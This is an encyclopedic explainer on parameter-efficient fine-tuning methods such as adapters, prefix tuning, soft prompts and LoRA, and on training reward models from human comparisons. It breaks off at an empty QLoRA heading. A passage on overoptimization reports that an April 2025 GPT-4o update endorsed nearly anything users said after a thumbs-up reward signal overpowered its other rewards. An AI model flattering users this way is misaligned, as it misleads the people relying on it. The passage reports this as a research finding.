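# Parameter-efficient fine-tuning and its use for reward models

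## Fine-tuning, reward models and what overfitting means

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is a group of methods for adapting a large pretrained neural network to a new task. These methods train a small share of the network's weights, or small additions to the network, and keep the rest frozen. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a pretrained model is one that has already learned from a very large body of general text or images. The older approach, full fine-tuning, continues training all of the weights.

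A reward model is a model adapted to score answers. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which should be higher for answers that people prefer. Developers use these scores to improve chatbots and image generators. The training data are human comparisons, which are slow to collect and often contradict each other, and a network with billions of adjustable weights can memorize a few thousand of them. Whether training fewer weights helps depends partly on what memorization means for a reward model and on which of several failures developers want to prevent.

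### What full fine-tuning changes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. A token's current vector is called its hidden state. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and both add their results to the hidden state instead of replacing it.

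Attention moves information between tokens. Three weight matrices turn each token's hidden state into a query, a key and a value. The layer takes the dot product of a token's query with the key of each token it can attend to, which in a text generator means itself and the earlier ones. It divides each result by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, and applies softmax, which converts the results into positive shares that add up to 1. The token then receives the average of the values, weighted by those shares. The formula for all tokens at once is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. Several "heads" do this in parallel, each with its own smaller projections, and a fourth matrix, the output matrix, merges their outputs.

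The feed-forward part handles each token separately. It widens the hidden state, applies a simple nonlinear function and narrows the result. The original design used two matrices for this. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed gated versions with three. One of these, SwiGLU, is now standard in open models such as Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026).

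*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions of Meta's 8-billion-weight model. Its key and value matrices are smaller than the query matrix because four query heads share each key-value head. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes this sharing as an option in several architectures.

| Matrices in one layer of Llama 3 8B | Size | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
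| Key | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4.2 million |
| Value | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4.2 million |
| Output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Feed-forward (three matrices) | 4,096 × 14,336 each | 176.2 million |

Each layer therefore has 218 million weights, four fifths of them in the feed-forward part, and the 32 layers together have about 7 billion. Most of the remaining billion are in the tables that convert tokens into vectors and back.

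Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights. Each training step runs some examples through the model, measures the error with a loss function, and computes a gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. An optimizer then adjusts the weights. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for each trained weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, as *On the Duality between Gradient Transformations and Adapters* (2025) explains. In *FlashOptim*, Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues (2026) count 4 bytes each for the weight, the gradient and the two averages, or 16 bytes per weight. For 8 billion weights this comes to 128 gigabytes, not including the intermediate results that the model must store to compute gradients. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, memory use peaked at 175 GiB.

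Fine-tuning on a small dataset takes little computation, so memory is often the limit, as *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) points out. Many graphics cards hold 40 or 80 gigabytes. A frozen weight needs neither a gradient nor running averages, and LoRA, a popular method that trains small additions to a frozen model, takes around 2 bytes per weight of the full model, according to the same paper. Better optimizers have narrowed the gap between LoRA and training every weight. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues reduced Adam's memory use to 7 bytes per weight, and peak memory for the 8B model to 113 GiB, with no measurable loss of quality. Saving memory is still a good reason to freeze weights, but it is not evidence that the resulting model judges answers better.

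### From comparisons to a score

To build a reward model, developers usually start from a pretrained language model, called the backbone. They replace its last layer, which predicts the next token from hidden states, with a reward head that turns a hidden state into a single score. If the backbone's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, the simplest head has only 4,096 weights. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI's InstructGPT team built a reward model this way from a 6-billion-weight version of GPT-3.

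The training data are preference pairs: two outputs for the same input, with a label for the one that a person preferred. The usual loss comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between the two scores:

probability that A beats B = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

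The Bradley-Terry loss for a pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. If the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the other, the model gives the label a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it.

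The loss keeps falling as the score gap widens but never reaches zero, which can cause overfitting when each pair has a single label. If 73 people in 100 would choose answer A, a gap of 1 in A's favor fits them best, with an average loss of 0.58. But the dataset probably holds only one label for the pair, "A". On that label, the loss is 0.31 for a gap of 1 and less than 0.01 for a gap of 5, so training favors the wider gap. Over all hundred people, a gap of 5 gives an average loss of about 1.35, roughly twice the loss from scoring both answers the same.

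A trained reward model has two main uses. In best-of-n sampling, a language model generates n outputs and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its outputs score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the original model.

### Overfitting, overoptimization and forgetting

Overfitting means fitting the training comparisons at the expense of accuracy on new ones. The InstructGPT team's first reward model overfitted within one pass over the data. Labellers had ranked 4 to 9 answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, and the team had shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, so each answer was used in up to eight separate updates. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into a single update stopped the overfitting and gave much better validation accuracy.

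The standard measure is held-out accuracy, the share of unseen preference pairs in which the model gives the preferred output the higher score. Random guessing gets 50%. Accuracy also depends on which unseen pairs are used. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, trained reward models on a large collection called Unified-Feedback and tested them on held-out pairs from it and on three other datasets with different kinds of prompts and answers. Accuracy on the other datasets is called out-of-distribution accuracy. On the held-out Unified-Feedback pairs, an ordinary reward model with a 2-billion-weight backbone scored 72.1% after training on 400,000 comparisons and 68.8% after training on 40,000.

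Overoptimization happens later, when someone uses a reward model's score and pushes it so high that true quality falls. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that endorsed nearly anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* of a course on learning from human feedback that a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the main rewards, while offline benchmarks looked good and trial users preferred the new version. Lambert separates this from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on a held-out sample of the same task, whereas in overoptimization the score can rise on validation data too, because it no longer matches what people want.

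Held-out accuracy cannot show this directly, and asking people to judge the outputs at every stage of optimization would be too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model to stand in for true preferences. This model had 6 billion weights and labelled 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimized a language model against each proxy, and scored the outputs with both the proxy and the gold model. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

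For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the formula d(α − βd), where α and β are fitted constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected outputs have moved from the language model's usual ones. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but making four passes over the same data did not help.

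Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-weight gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The largest gain from optimization grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added less than the one before. The explanation is that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, a proxy has no information about the quality of any others, and the best of 2M random draws from a bell curve lies only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. The safe amount of optimization, measured as KL divergence, therefore grows with the logarithm of M, and a developer with few comparisons should stop early. A gold model stands in for human judges, but its labels are more consistent than theirs, and neither study shows that human preferences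 would follow the same curve.

Forgetting means losing abilities that the backbone had before fine-tuning. For example, the InstructGPT models did worse on some public language tests after reinforcement learning, so the team mixed pretraining text back into the training to recover the lost performance. Forgetting is easy to measure by testing the earlier abilities before and after fine-tuning.

A reward model no longer generates text, but it still relies on what the backbone learned about language. Yang and colleagues point out that the reward head is randomly initialized, and that training the backbone through such a head can distort the backbone's features and lower out-of-distribution accuracy. Forgetting in a reward model may therefore first appear as poor judgement on unfamiliar prompts, which is easy to mistake for overfitting.

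### Few comparisons, and noisy ones

For each comparison, a person has to read two answers, which are sometimes long or technical, and decide between them. InstructGPT's reward data covered 33,000 prompts and came from about 40 contractors. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset with specialist labellers for code and science, has 40,476 samples, more than four times as many as its predecessor. A project that needs labels for one company's documents or one person's taste may have a few hundred.

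People also disagree about which response is better, which limits the held-out accuracy a reward model can reach. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group did so 77.3% of the time. If two people agree on 73% of pairs, even a perfect model will match a single person's labels on only 73% to 84% of them. The figure is 73% if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 84% if every pair is equally contentious.

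Other datasets are noisier. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between answers from HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Their choices matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time; the dataset's creators had reported 63% agreement between researchers and labellers. Wu also secretly swapped some of the choices before asking people to justify them, and people failed to notice 91% of the swaps. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the HH-RLHF labels are wrong, against less than 4% in an earlier HelpSteer dataset. The amount of noise evidently depends a great deal on how the labels were collected and which samples the publishers dropped. HelpSteer3-Preference has an agreement score (weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) of 0.89. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang,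 Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a score of 0.39 for HelpSteer2 after restoring the high-disagreement samples that the public release leaves out.

Much of this "noise" is real disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of pairs in another dataset, MultiPref. They traced most of these to matters on which reasonable people differ, such as length, format and vague prompts. Standard reward models gave contested pairs score gaps similar to those of pairs on which everyone agreed, an overconfidence that single labels encourage.

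Accuracy also falls slowly as the share of wrong training labels grows. Wu reversed a random share of the HH-RLHF training labels and retrained two reward models. With 10% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving once 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Comparing two fine-tuning methods by accuracy alone could therefore miss a real difference in how much label noise each has fitted.

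### Vision-language models

Reward models for images start from one of two kinds of vision-language model. The first has two matched encoders, one for images and one for text, that each turn their input into a single vector. Training makes the vectors of an image and its caption similar, so the similarity measures how well a text fits a picture. The second kind is a text generator that also takes images as input. An image encoder produces a series of vectors, a small connecting network converts them to the width of a language model's token vectors, and the language model processes them along with the words. The matched encoders already produce a rough score, while the text generator needs a reward head or has to be prompted for a verdict. Human labels are no less noisy for images than for text. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models of the text-generating kind,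 three people judged each pair of free-form answers, and better instructions raised the share of comparisons without disagreement from 63% to 75%.

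## Bottleneck adapters, prefix tuning and other small additions

Most developers who fine-tune a language model with its weights frozen now use LoRA, which learns a change to the existing weight matrices. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers proposed several other methods, which put the trained weights in new layers, in the attention calculation or in the input. Experiments with these methods gave some of the first evidence that a mostly frozen model can do better than a fully fine-tuned one when data are scarce.

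### Bottleneck adapters

In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) wanted to adapt one model to many tasks without storing a full copy of it for each. They inserted small two-layer networks, now known as bottleneck adapters, into every transformer layer, one after the attention part and one after the feed-forward part. Each adapter processes that part's output just before the layer adds it to the hidden state.

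A bottleneck adapter handles each token separately. It receives a vector h of d numbers and multiplies it by a matrix D (the down-projection), which leaves only m numbers, where m is much smaller than d. It then applies a simple nonlinear function f and multiplies the result by a second matrix U (the up-projection), which restores the original width. Finally, it adds the result to the vector it received:

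h ← h + f(hD)U

With a bias for each matrix, one adapter has 2md + d + m weights. For d = 4,096 and m = 64, this is 528,448.

Adding h back is called a residual connection. If D and U start close to zero, the adapter passes h on almost unchanged, so the network initially behaves like the pretrained one. Houlsby and colleagues drew the starting weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. Smaller standard deviations worked equally well, but larger ones lowered accuracy, and training could fail if the adapter initially changed h too much.

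Training updates only the adapters, a new output layer for the task, and the layer-normalization weights, which rescale the hidden states. At inference, every token passes through all the adapters.

Houlsby and colleagues tested adapters on BERT-Large, a 330-million-weight model, using GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Adapters averaged 80.0 and full fine-tuning 80.4, despite training only 3.6% as many weights per task with adapters. On the smallest dataset, RTE, adapters scored 71.5 and full fine-tuning 70.1, but the adapter score was only 68.8 when the adapter width was fixed at 64 for every task instead of chosen for each one.

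The trained adapters mattered most in the upper layers. Removing the adapters from any single layer of a smaller BERT model lowered performance by at most 2%, and on one large task removing them from the five lowest layers made almost no difference. Removing all the adapters left the model predicting the most common answer.

### Prefix tuning

A written instruction can change a language model's behavior without changing its weights. Prefix tuning does this with trained vectors instead of words. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) placed a few extra positions before the input and trained a key and a value for each position in every layer. The input tokens attend to these positions as if they were earlier tokens.

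Let q be a token's query, and let K and V hold the keys and values of the tokens it can attend to. If P holds the trained keys and R the trained values, an attention head computes

softmax(q[P; K]ᵀ/√d)[R; V]

where the semicolon means that the trained rows sit on top of the ordinary ones. He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, rewrote this as a weighted average:

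(1 − λ) × (attention over the input) + λ × (attention over the prefix)

Here λ is the total share of a token's attention that goes to the prefix, and it differs from token to token. Suppose a token gives 60% of its attention to one input token and 40% to another. If a prefix then takes 20%, the two shares fall to 48% and 32%, but their ratio is still 3 to 2.

The prefix term, softmax(qPᵀ/√d)R, has much the same form as a bottleneck adapter. Both multiply by a narrow matrix, apply a nonlinear function and multiply by a second matrix. He et al. point out that the length of the prefix corresponds to the adapter's width.

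Li and Liang found that training P and R directly was unstable and very sensitive to the learning rate and the starting values. They therefore trained a shorter vector for each position (512 numbers for one task, 800 for another) and a feed-forward network that expanded it into that position's keys and values for all layers. After training, they saved the keys and values and discarded the network. In *Revisiting Prefix-tuning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) suggest that this helps because a position's key and value come from the same short vector, which reduces the number of examples needed to estimate them.

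This reparametrization also makes the number of trained weights an ambiguous measure. *PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) trained 34 million weights for a prefix of length 32 on Llama 3 8B, but the keys and values that remain after training are only about 2 million numbers.

Li and Liang's main experiments used GPT-2 to turn tables of facts into sentences, and measured the overlap with human-written text using a score called BLEU. On a dataset of about 50,000 restaurant descriptions, GPT-2 Medium scored 69.7 with a prefix of about 250,000 weights and 68.2 with full fine-tuning. Prefix tuning did worse than full fine-tuning at summarizing news articles. On a different overlap score, the summarization model BART reached 36.05 with a prefix that had 2% as many weights as the model, and 37.25 with full fine-tuning.

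Li and Liang tested prefix tuning on training sets of 50, 100, 200 and 500 examples, drawing five sets of each size and training twice on each. On table descriptions, prefix tuning beat full fine-tuning by 2.9 BLEU on average, and the gap narrowed as the training sets grew. At these sizes, prefixes that started from the model's own keys and values for real words did much better than random ones, even when the words were unrelated to the task.

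Li and Liang also tested topics missing from the training data. Full fine-tuning of GPT-2 Medium scored 64.2 on familiar topics but only 27.7 on new ones, while prefix tuning scored 62.9 and 45.6. The gap between the methods on new topics was much smaller with GPT-2 Large, where full fine-tuning reached 43.1 and prefix tuning 47.7. Training fewer weights did not by itself improve results on new topics. When Li and Liang trained only the top two layers of GPT-2 Medium and froze the rest, the score was 18.9, worse than with full fine-tuning. Bottleneck adapters, which like a prefix leave all the pretrained layers intact, reached 48.3. Li and Liang suggest that preserving the pretrained weights helps, but leave the reason open.

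Prefix tuning can overfit when the prefix is too long. Performance peaked at a prefix length of 10 for table descriptions and 200 for summaries. Longer prefixes fitted the training data better but did slightly worse on the test data.

### Soft prompts

A soft prompt is simpler than a prefix. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) trained vectors only at the input, before the vectors of the input's tokens. The frozen layers process the trained vectors and the text together. A developer only has to store the trained vectors and put them in front of each new input at inference.

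In a text generator, where each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones, a soft prompt is a special case of a prefix. The prompt comes first, so its keys and values in every layer depend on the trained vectors alone, and a developer could compute them once and save them as a prefix. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves this by induction over the layers. Not every prefix can be produced by a soft prompt, because a prefix has separate trained numbers in every layer. When Li and Liang trained only input vectors for GPT-2 Medium instead of a full prefix, the BLEU score on restaurant descriptions fell from 69.7 to about 62.

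Lester and colleagues found that soft prompts were well behind full fine-tuning on smaller models but matched it on the largest. They tested models from the T5 family, with up to 11 billion weights, on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. The largest model also did well with a single trained vector, and the choice of starting values no longer made a difference. Most of the smaller models needed more than one vector, but going beyond 20 helped little.

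Lester and colleagues also tested whether freezing the model reduces overfitting to one kind of text. They trained on questions about Wikipedia articles, where soft prompts and full fine-tuning scored almost the same (94.8 and 94.9), and then tested on six other question-answering datasets without further training. Soft prompts did better on four and worse on two. The gain was 12.5 points on questions from school textbooks, but the other five differences ranged from −1.8 to +1.2 and averaged about zero. They also trained on pairs of similar questions and tested on pairs of news sentences, where soft prompts were 3.2 points more accurate. When they swapped the training and test data, the two methods were about equal. The tests show that a frozen model can transfer much better in some cases, but they don't show a general advantage.

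### Biases, scaling vectors and top layers

Some methods train even fewer parameters, or train existing weights instead of adding new ones. After multiplying by a weight matrix, a network often adds a vector called a bias. In *BitFit*, Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) trained only the biases of BERT models. On small and medium-sized datasets, this was competitive with full fine-tuning and sometimes better. They see this as evidence that fine-tuning mainly brings out knowledge the model already has.

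*Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) presents IA³, a method that multiplies each layer's keys, values and feed-forward activations by trained scaling vectors instead of adding to them. Each vector has one number per dimension. The paper also builds a fixed training recipe on IA³ for tasks with few examples. This recipe was more accurate than putting the examples in the prompt, and it beat the previous best result on the RAFT benchmark by 6 percentage points.

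Training only the top layers is the oldest of these methods and the least parameter-efficient. On MNLI, a large test of whether one sentence follows from another, Houlsby and colleagues got 77.8% by training BERT's top layer, 83.7% with adapters that had less than a quarter as many weights, and 84.4% with full fine-tuning. On 17 other classification tasks, training the best number of top layers for each task averaged 74.0%, slightly above full fine-tuning at 73.7% and adapters at 73.3%, but it required training about half of the network.

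The following counts are for a model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and ordinary multi-head attention, in which every query head has its own keys and values. The feed-forward part has two matrices and is four times as wide as the hidden state. Together, the layers have about 6.4 billion weights.

| What developers train | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Top layer only | 12 × 4,096² | 201 million |
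| Bottleneck adapters of width 64, two per layer | 64 adapters × 528,448 | 33.8 million |
| Prefix of length 10 | 10 positions × 32 layers × 2 × 4,096 | 2.6 million |
| Attention and feed-forward biases | 32 layers × 36,864 | 1.2 million |
| Scaling vectors | 32 layers × (4,096 + 4,096 + 16,384) | 786,000 |
| Soft prompt of length 20 | 20 × 4,096 | 82,000 |

A prefix of the same length has fewer parameters in a model with shared key-value heads. In Llama 3 8B, where keys and values each have 1,024 numbers, a prefix of length 10 has about 655,000 parameters.

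### Slower inference, lost context and unstable training

Bottleneck adapters slow a model down by more than their size suggests. Graphics cards are fast because they do many calculations at once, but an adapter can't start until the part before it has finished, and the next part has to wait for the adapter. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) measured the delay on GPT-2 Medium. Houlsby's design raised the processing time for a single short input from 19.8 to 25.8 milliseconds, or 30%, but the increase was only 3% for 32 longer inputs processed at once. *zFLoRA* (2025) reports that small adapters still add a disproportionate delay on a faster card, the Nvidia H100.

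LoRA avoids the delay because developers can add its trained matrices to the frozen ones before using the model. Bottleneck adapters can't be merged this way because they contain a nonlinear function. For a reward model, the delay depends on how the model is used. Best-of-n sampling produces many answers to score at the same time, which is closer to the case with the 3% increase.

Prefixes and soft prompts add no layers, and Li and Liang found that even long prefixes had a negligible effect on speed. Both methods take up positions that the input could otherwise use, though. This was a significant drawback when GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens, but losing 20 or 100 positions matters little for a model that accepts far longer inputs.

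Unstable training is the more serious weakness. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-3's performance dropped significantly with more than 256 soft-prompt vectors or more than 32 prefix positions. They suspect that long prompts make the input too unlike the pretraining text. Starting values also contribute, because a new prefix immediately takes attention away from the input, whereas a bottleneck adapter can start with almost no effect. LLaMA-Adapter, a variant described in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, computes attention over the prefix separately and multiplies the result by a trained factor that starts at zero.

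### What a prefix can and cannot change

In the earlier example, the prefix reduced the attention on both input tokens but left their ratio at 3 to 2. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* argues that, in general, prefixes and soft prompts are strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning, because they can't change how attention is divided among the input tokens and can only push the output in a fixed set of directions. If so, neither method could train a model to do a task that requires it to attend to different words than before.

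Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, dispute that this explains the poor results on modern models. The ratio stays fixed only within one layer. A prefix in the first layer changes the hidden states entering the second, which changes the queries and keys there and therefore the ratios. Wang and colleagues measured attention in large models and found that prefixes altered it considerably, even though the models performed badly.

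They attribute the problem to the prefix and the input competing for a fixed amount of attention. If all positions had equal attention scores, a prefix of length 10 would receive half the attention when the input has 10 tokens and about 1% when it has 1,000. A prefix much longer than the input can therefore leave the input with little attention, and vice versa. A reward model has to compare answers of different lengths, so a prefix might influence its judgement of a short answer more than of a long one.

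To fix this, Wang and colleagues take the trained part out of the softmax and add a term that a trained matrix computes from the query. With few training examples, this beat prefix tuning by 29.4 percentage points and LoRA by 8.1, averaged over six settings. The result supports their diagnosis, but the new method is also more flexible than a prefix and closer in form to a bottleneck adapter.

Prefixes and soft prompts have two further limits. First, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) points out that they don't directly change the feed-forward layers, which many researchers think store much of a model's factual knowledge. Second, no prompt can be optimal for some target tasks, and optimal performance on them requires changing the weights. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) treat a pretrained model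 as a predictor that has learned a range of tasks and uses its input, including any trained prompt, as evidence about which one it faces. Whether judging answers is a task that requires changing the weights probably depends on how closely the labellers' standards match judgements that the model met in pretraining.

### Comparisons with LoRA

In Hu and colleagues' original tests on GPT-3, bottleneck adapters scored almost as well as LoRA but needed more weights. Adapters with 40 million weights scored 91.5% on MNLI, while LoRA scored 91.7% with 4.7 million. Prefix tuning scored 89.5%, the same as full fine-tuning.

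Belanec and colleagues compared seven methods on the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, using 27 datasets covering language understanding, mathematics and code. They included most of the methods above and one that trains only the layer-normalization weights. Llama 3 has no biases in its attention matrices, so they added some for bias-only training.

| Method | Weights trained | Average score |
|---|---|---|
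| LoRA | 14.7 million | 80.1 |
| Layer normalization only | 266,000 | 77.8 |
| Biases only | 164,000 | 75.3 |
| Scaling vectors (IA³) | 197,000 | 74.7 |
| Soft prompt, length 100 | 410,000 | 50.0 |
| Prefix, length 32 | 34.2 million | 45.9 |

Averaging the paper's scores for each dataset gives somewhat different figures, such as 77.9 for LoRA, but the same order. By this measure, the model scored 56.6 before fine-tuning, so the soft prompt and the prefix lowered its average score. In some cases they made the model give the same answer every time.

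These two results probably reflect the training settings more than the methods. Belanec and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for everything and acknowledge that they did little tuning. Lester and colleagues trained their soft prompts at 0.3, 6,000 times higher, though with a different optimizer. The benchmark still shows that soft prompts and prefixes are a poor choice for anyone who can't search for good settings, and a project with a few hundred comparisons has little data to spare for such a search.

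The smallest methods had no clear advantage on small datasets. On CommitmentBank, a small dataset, LoRA scored 83.9, while training scaling vectors, biases or layer normalization gave scores between 67 and 69. LoRA's results there varied more from run to run. On RTE, bias-only training scored slightly higher than LoRA, 87.0 to 85.7.

Freezing the backbone lets developers recover the original model by removing the trained part, but the model can still do worse while that part is in place. The original model scored 79.2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and fine-tuning it on examples from that dataset lowered the score with all seven methods.

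*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) gives a fairer comparison because it tuned the learning rate for each method. The task was to predict brain activity from a model's hidden states, which resembles reward modelling in that the output is a number rather than text. Bottleneck adapters achieved 72% to 79% of LoRA's improvement over a frozen backbone. Scaling vectors achieved 62% with 57,344 weights, less than 1% as many as LoRA used. The best learning rate for scaling vectors was 0.01, about 17 times LoRA's.

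Methods that add very few weights can lack the capacity for harder tasks. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) compared more than 12 methods in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and found that the methods that trained extremely few weights severely limited gains in reasoning. With LoRA, developers can raise the rank when a task needs more capacity, and the added weights cause no delay once merged into the model. This helps explain why developers favor LoRA. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it as the standard method, prefixes and soft prompts as niche choices, and bottleneck adapters as rarely used.

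## LoRA and its variants

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) learns a change to a frozen weight matrix as the product of two much thinner matrices. Hu and colleagues built on evidence that a pretrained model can learn a new task even when training can move its weights in only a few directions. They guessed that such a product could therefore represent the change to each weight matrix. How well LoRA learns compared with full fine-tuning depends heavily on the training settings, and poorly chosen settings can make it seem ineffective or make it seem to change the model only slightly.

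### The low-rank update

Let W be a frozen matrix that turns an input vector x into Wx. LoRA replaces it with

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, then A is r × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × r, where r is the rank. The layer's output becomes Wx + (α/r)B(Ax), where α is a constant that scales the update. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B expands them back to 4,096. This resembles a bottleneck adapter without the nonlinear function, but it runs alongside an existing matrix instead of after it.

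The product BA is also a sum of r terms. Each term takes the dot product of the input with one row of A, multiplies the corresponding column of B by the result, and adds that to the output. At rank 1, LoRA can change the output in only one direction, by an amount that depends on the input. At rank 8, it can use eight directions, while full fine-tuning can use all 4,096.

The full matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, A and B have 32,768 weights each, or 65,536 together, which is 1/256 as many. This count grows in proportion to the rank. Adapting all seven matrices in every layer of Llama 3 8B adds 2.6 million weights per unit of rank, or 21 million at rank 8 and 671 million at rank 256.

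### Initialization, training and scaling

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained one. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W′, which full fine-tuning would use to update the whole matrix. The chain rule gives

gradient for B = (α/r)GAᵀ

gradient for A = (α/r)BᵀG

If A and B both started at zero, their gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change. When only B starts at zero, the first step changes B but not A, and later steps change both. W stays fixed throughout.

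With plain gradient descent at learning rate η, the first step of full fine-tuning would change W by −ηG. The first step of LoRA sets B to −η(α/r)GAᵀ, which changes W′ by −η(α/r)²GAᵀA. Multiplying by AᵀA means the update changes only how the layer responds to the r input directions in A's rows. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compressing the gradient and then decompressing it. The r directions are random at first, but training A can turn them towards ones that suit the task.

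Dividing by r keeps the early updates about the same size at every rank. Each of the r pieces in BA has the same expected effect after the first step, so dividing their sum by r gives an average that doesn't depend on r. In September 2025, John Schulman and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published *LoRA Without Regret*, a detailed comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning. Early in training, their learning curves for different ranks were so similar that they suspected a bug.

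LoRA multiplies its weight update by α/r, where r is the rank. Fixing α at 32 gives a multiplier of 4 at rank 8 and 0.125 at rank 256. Another common choice, α = 2r, gives a multiplier of 2 at every rank. Two experiments with the same rank and learning rate can therefore make updates of quite different sizes if they set α differently.

### Merging the update into the model

After training, a developer can add (α/r)BA to W. The merged matrix has the same size as the original, so the model runs at its original speed. Subtracting this update recovers W, and the developer can then add an update for another task.

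The trained matrices take little storage. Hu and colleagues adapted only GPT-3's query and value matrices, at rank 4, which reduced the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions would need about 354 gigabytes, including one copy of the base model, while a hundred full copies would need 35 terabytes.

A merged model applies the same update to every input, so a server that batches requests for different adapters has to keep the small matrices separate and do extra arithmetic for each token.

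### Two thirds of the arithmetic

Freezing W also removes about a third of the arithmetic in a training pass. For each token and each N × N weight matrix, full fine-tuning computes the output, the gradient for the input (which earlier layers need), and the gradient for the weights. Each takes N² multiplications and additions. LoRA still needs the first two but not the gradient for W.

| Operation | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
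|---|---|---|
| Output of W | N² | N² |
| Gradient for the input | N² | N² |
| Gradient for W | N² | 0 |
| All operations on A and B | 0 | 6Nr |
| Total | 3N² | 2N² + 6Nr |

For an N × N weight matrix, LoRA at rank r needs 2/3 + 2r/N times as much arithmetic as full fine-tuning. When N = 4,096, that is 67% at rank 8 and 79% at rank 256, and the saving disappears at about rank 683. The count leaves out the attention calculation itself, which can be large for long texts.

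LoRA's measured effect on training time varies. When Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3, they processed 43.1 tokens per second on each graphics card with LoRA and 32.5 with full fine-tuning, so LoRA took about a quarter less time. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) found similar times per step for both methods in reinforcement learning, where generating answers also takes time (*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*). Full fine-tuning used more than twice as much memory as LoRA at rank 256.

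LoRA adds 2Nr operations to the forward pass, but at ordinary ranks it does not increase the arithmetic of a whole training pass, although He, Ye and colleagues state that it adds arithmetic in training. The extra steps can still add time, as they do with bottleneck adapters.

### QLoRA

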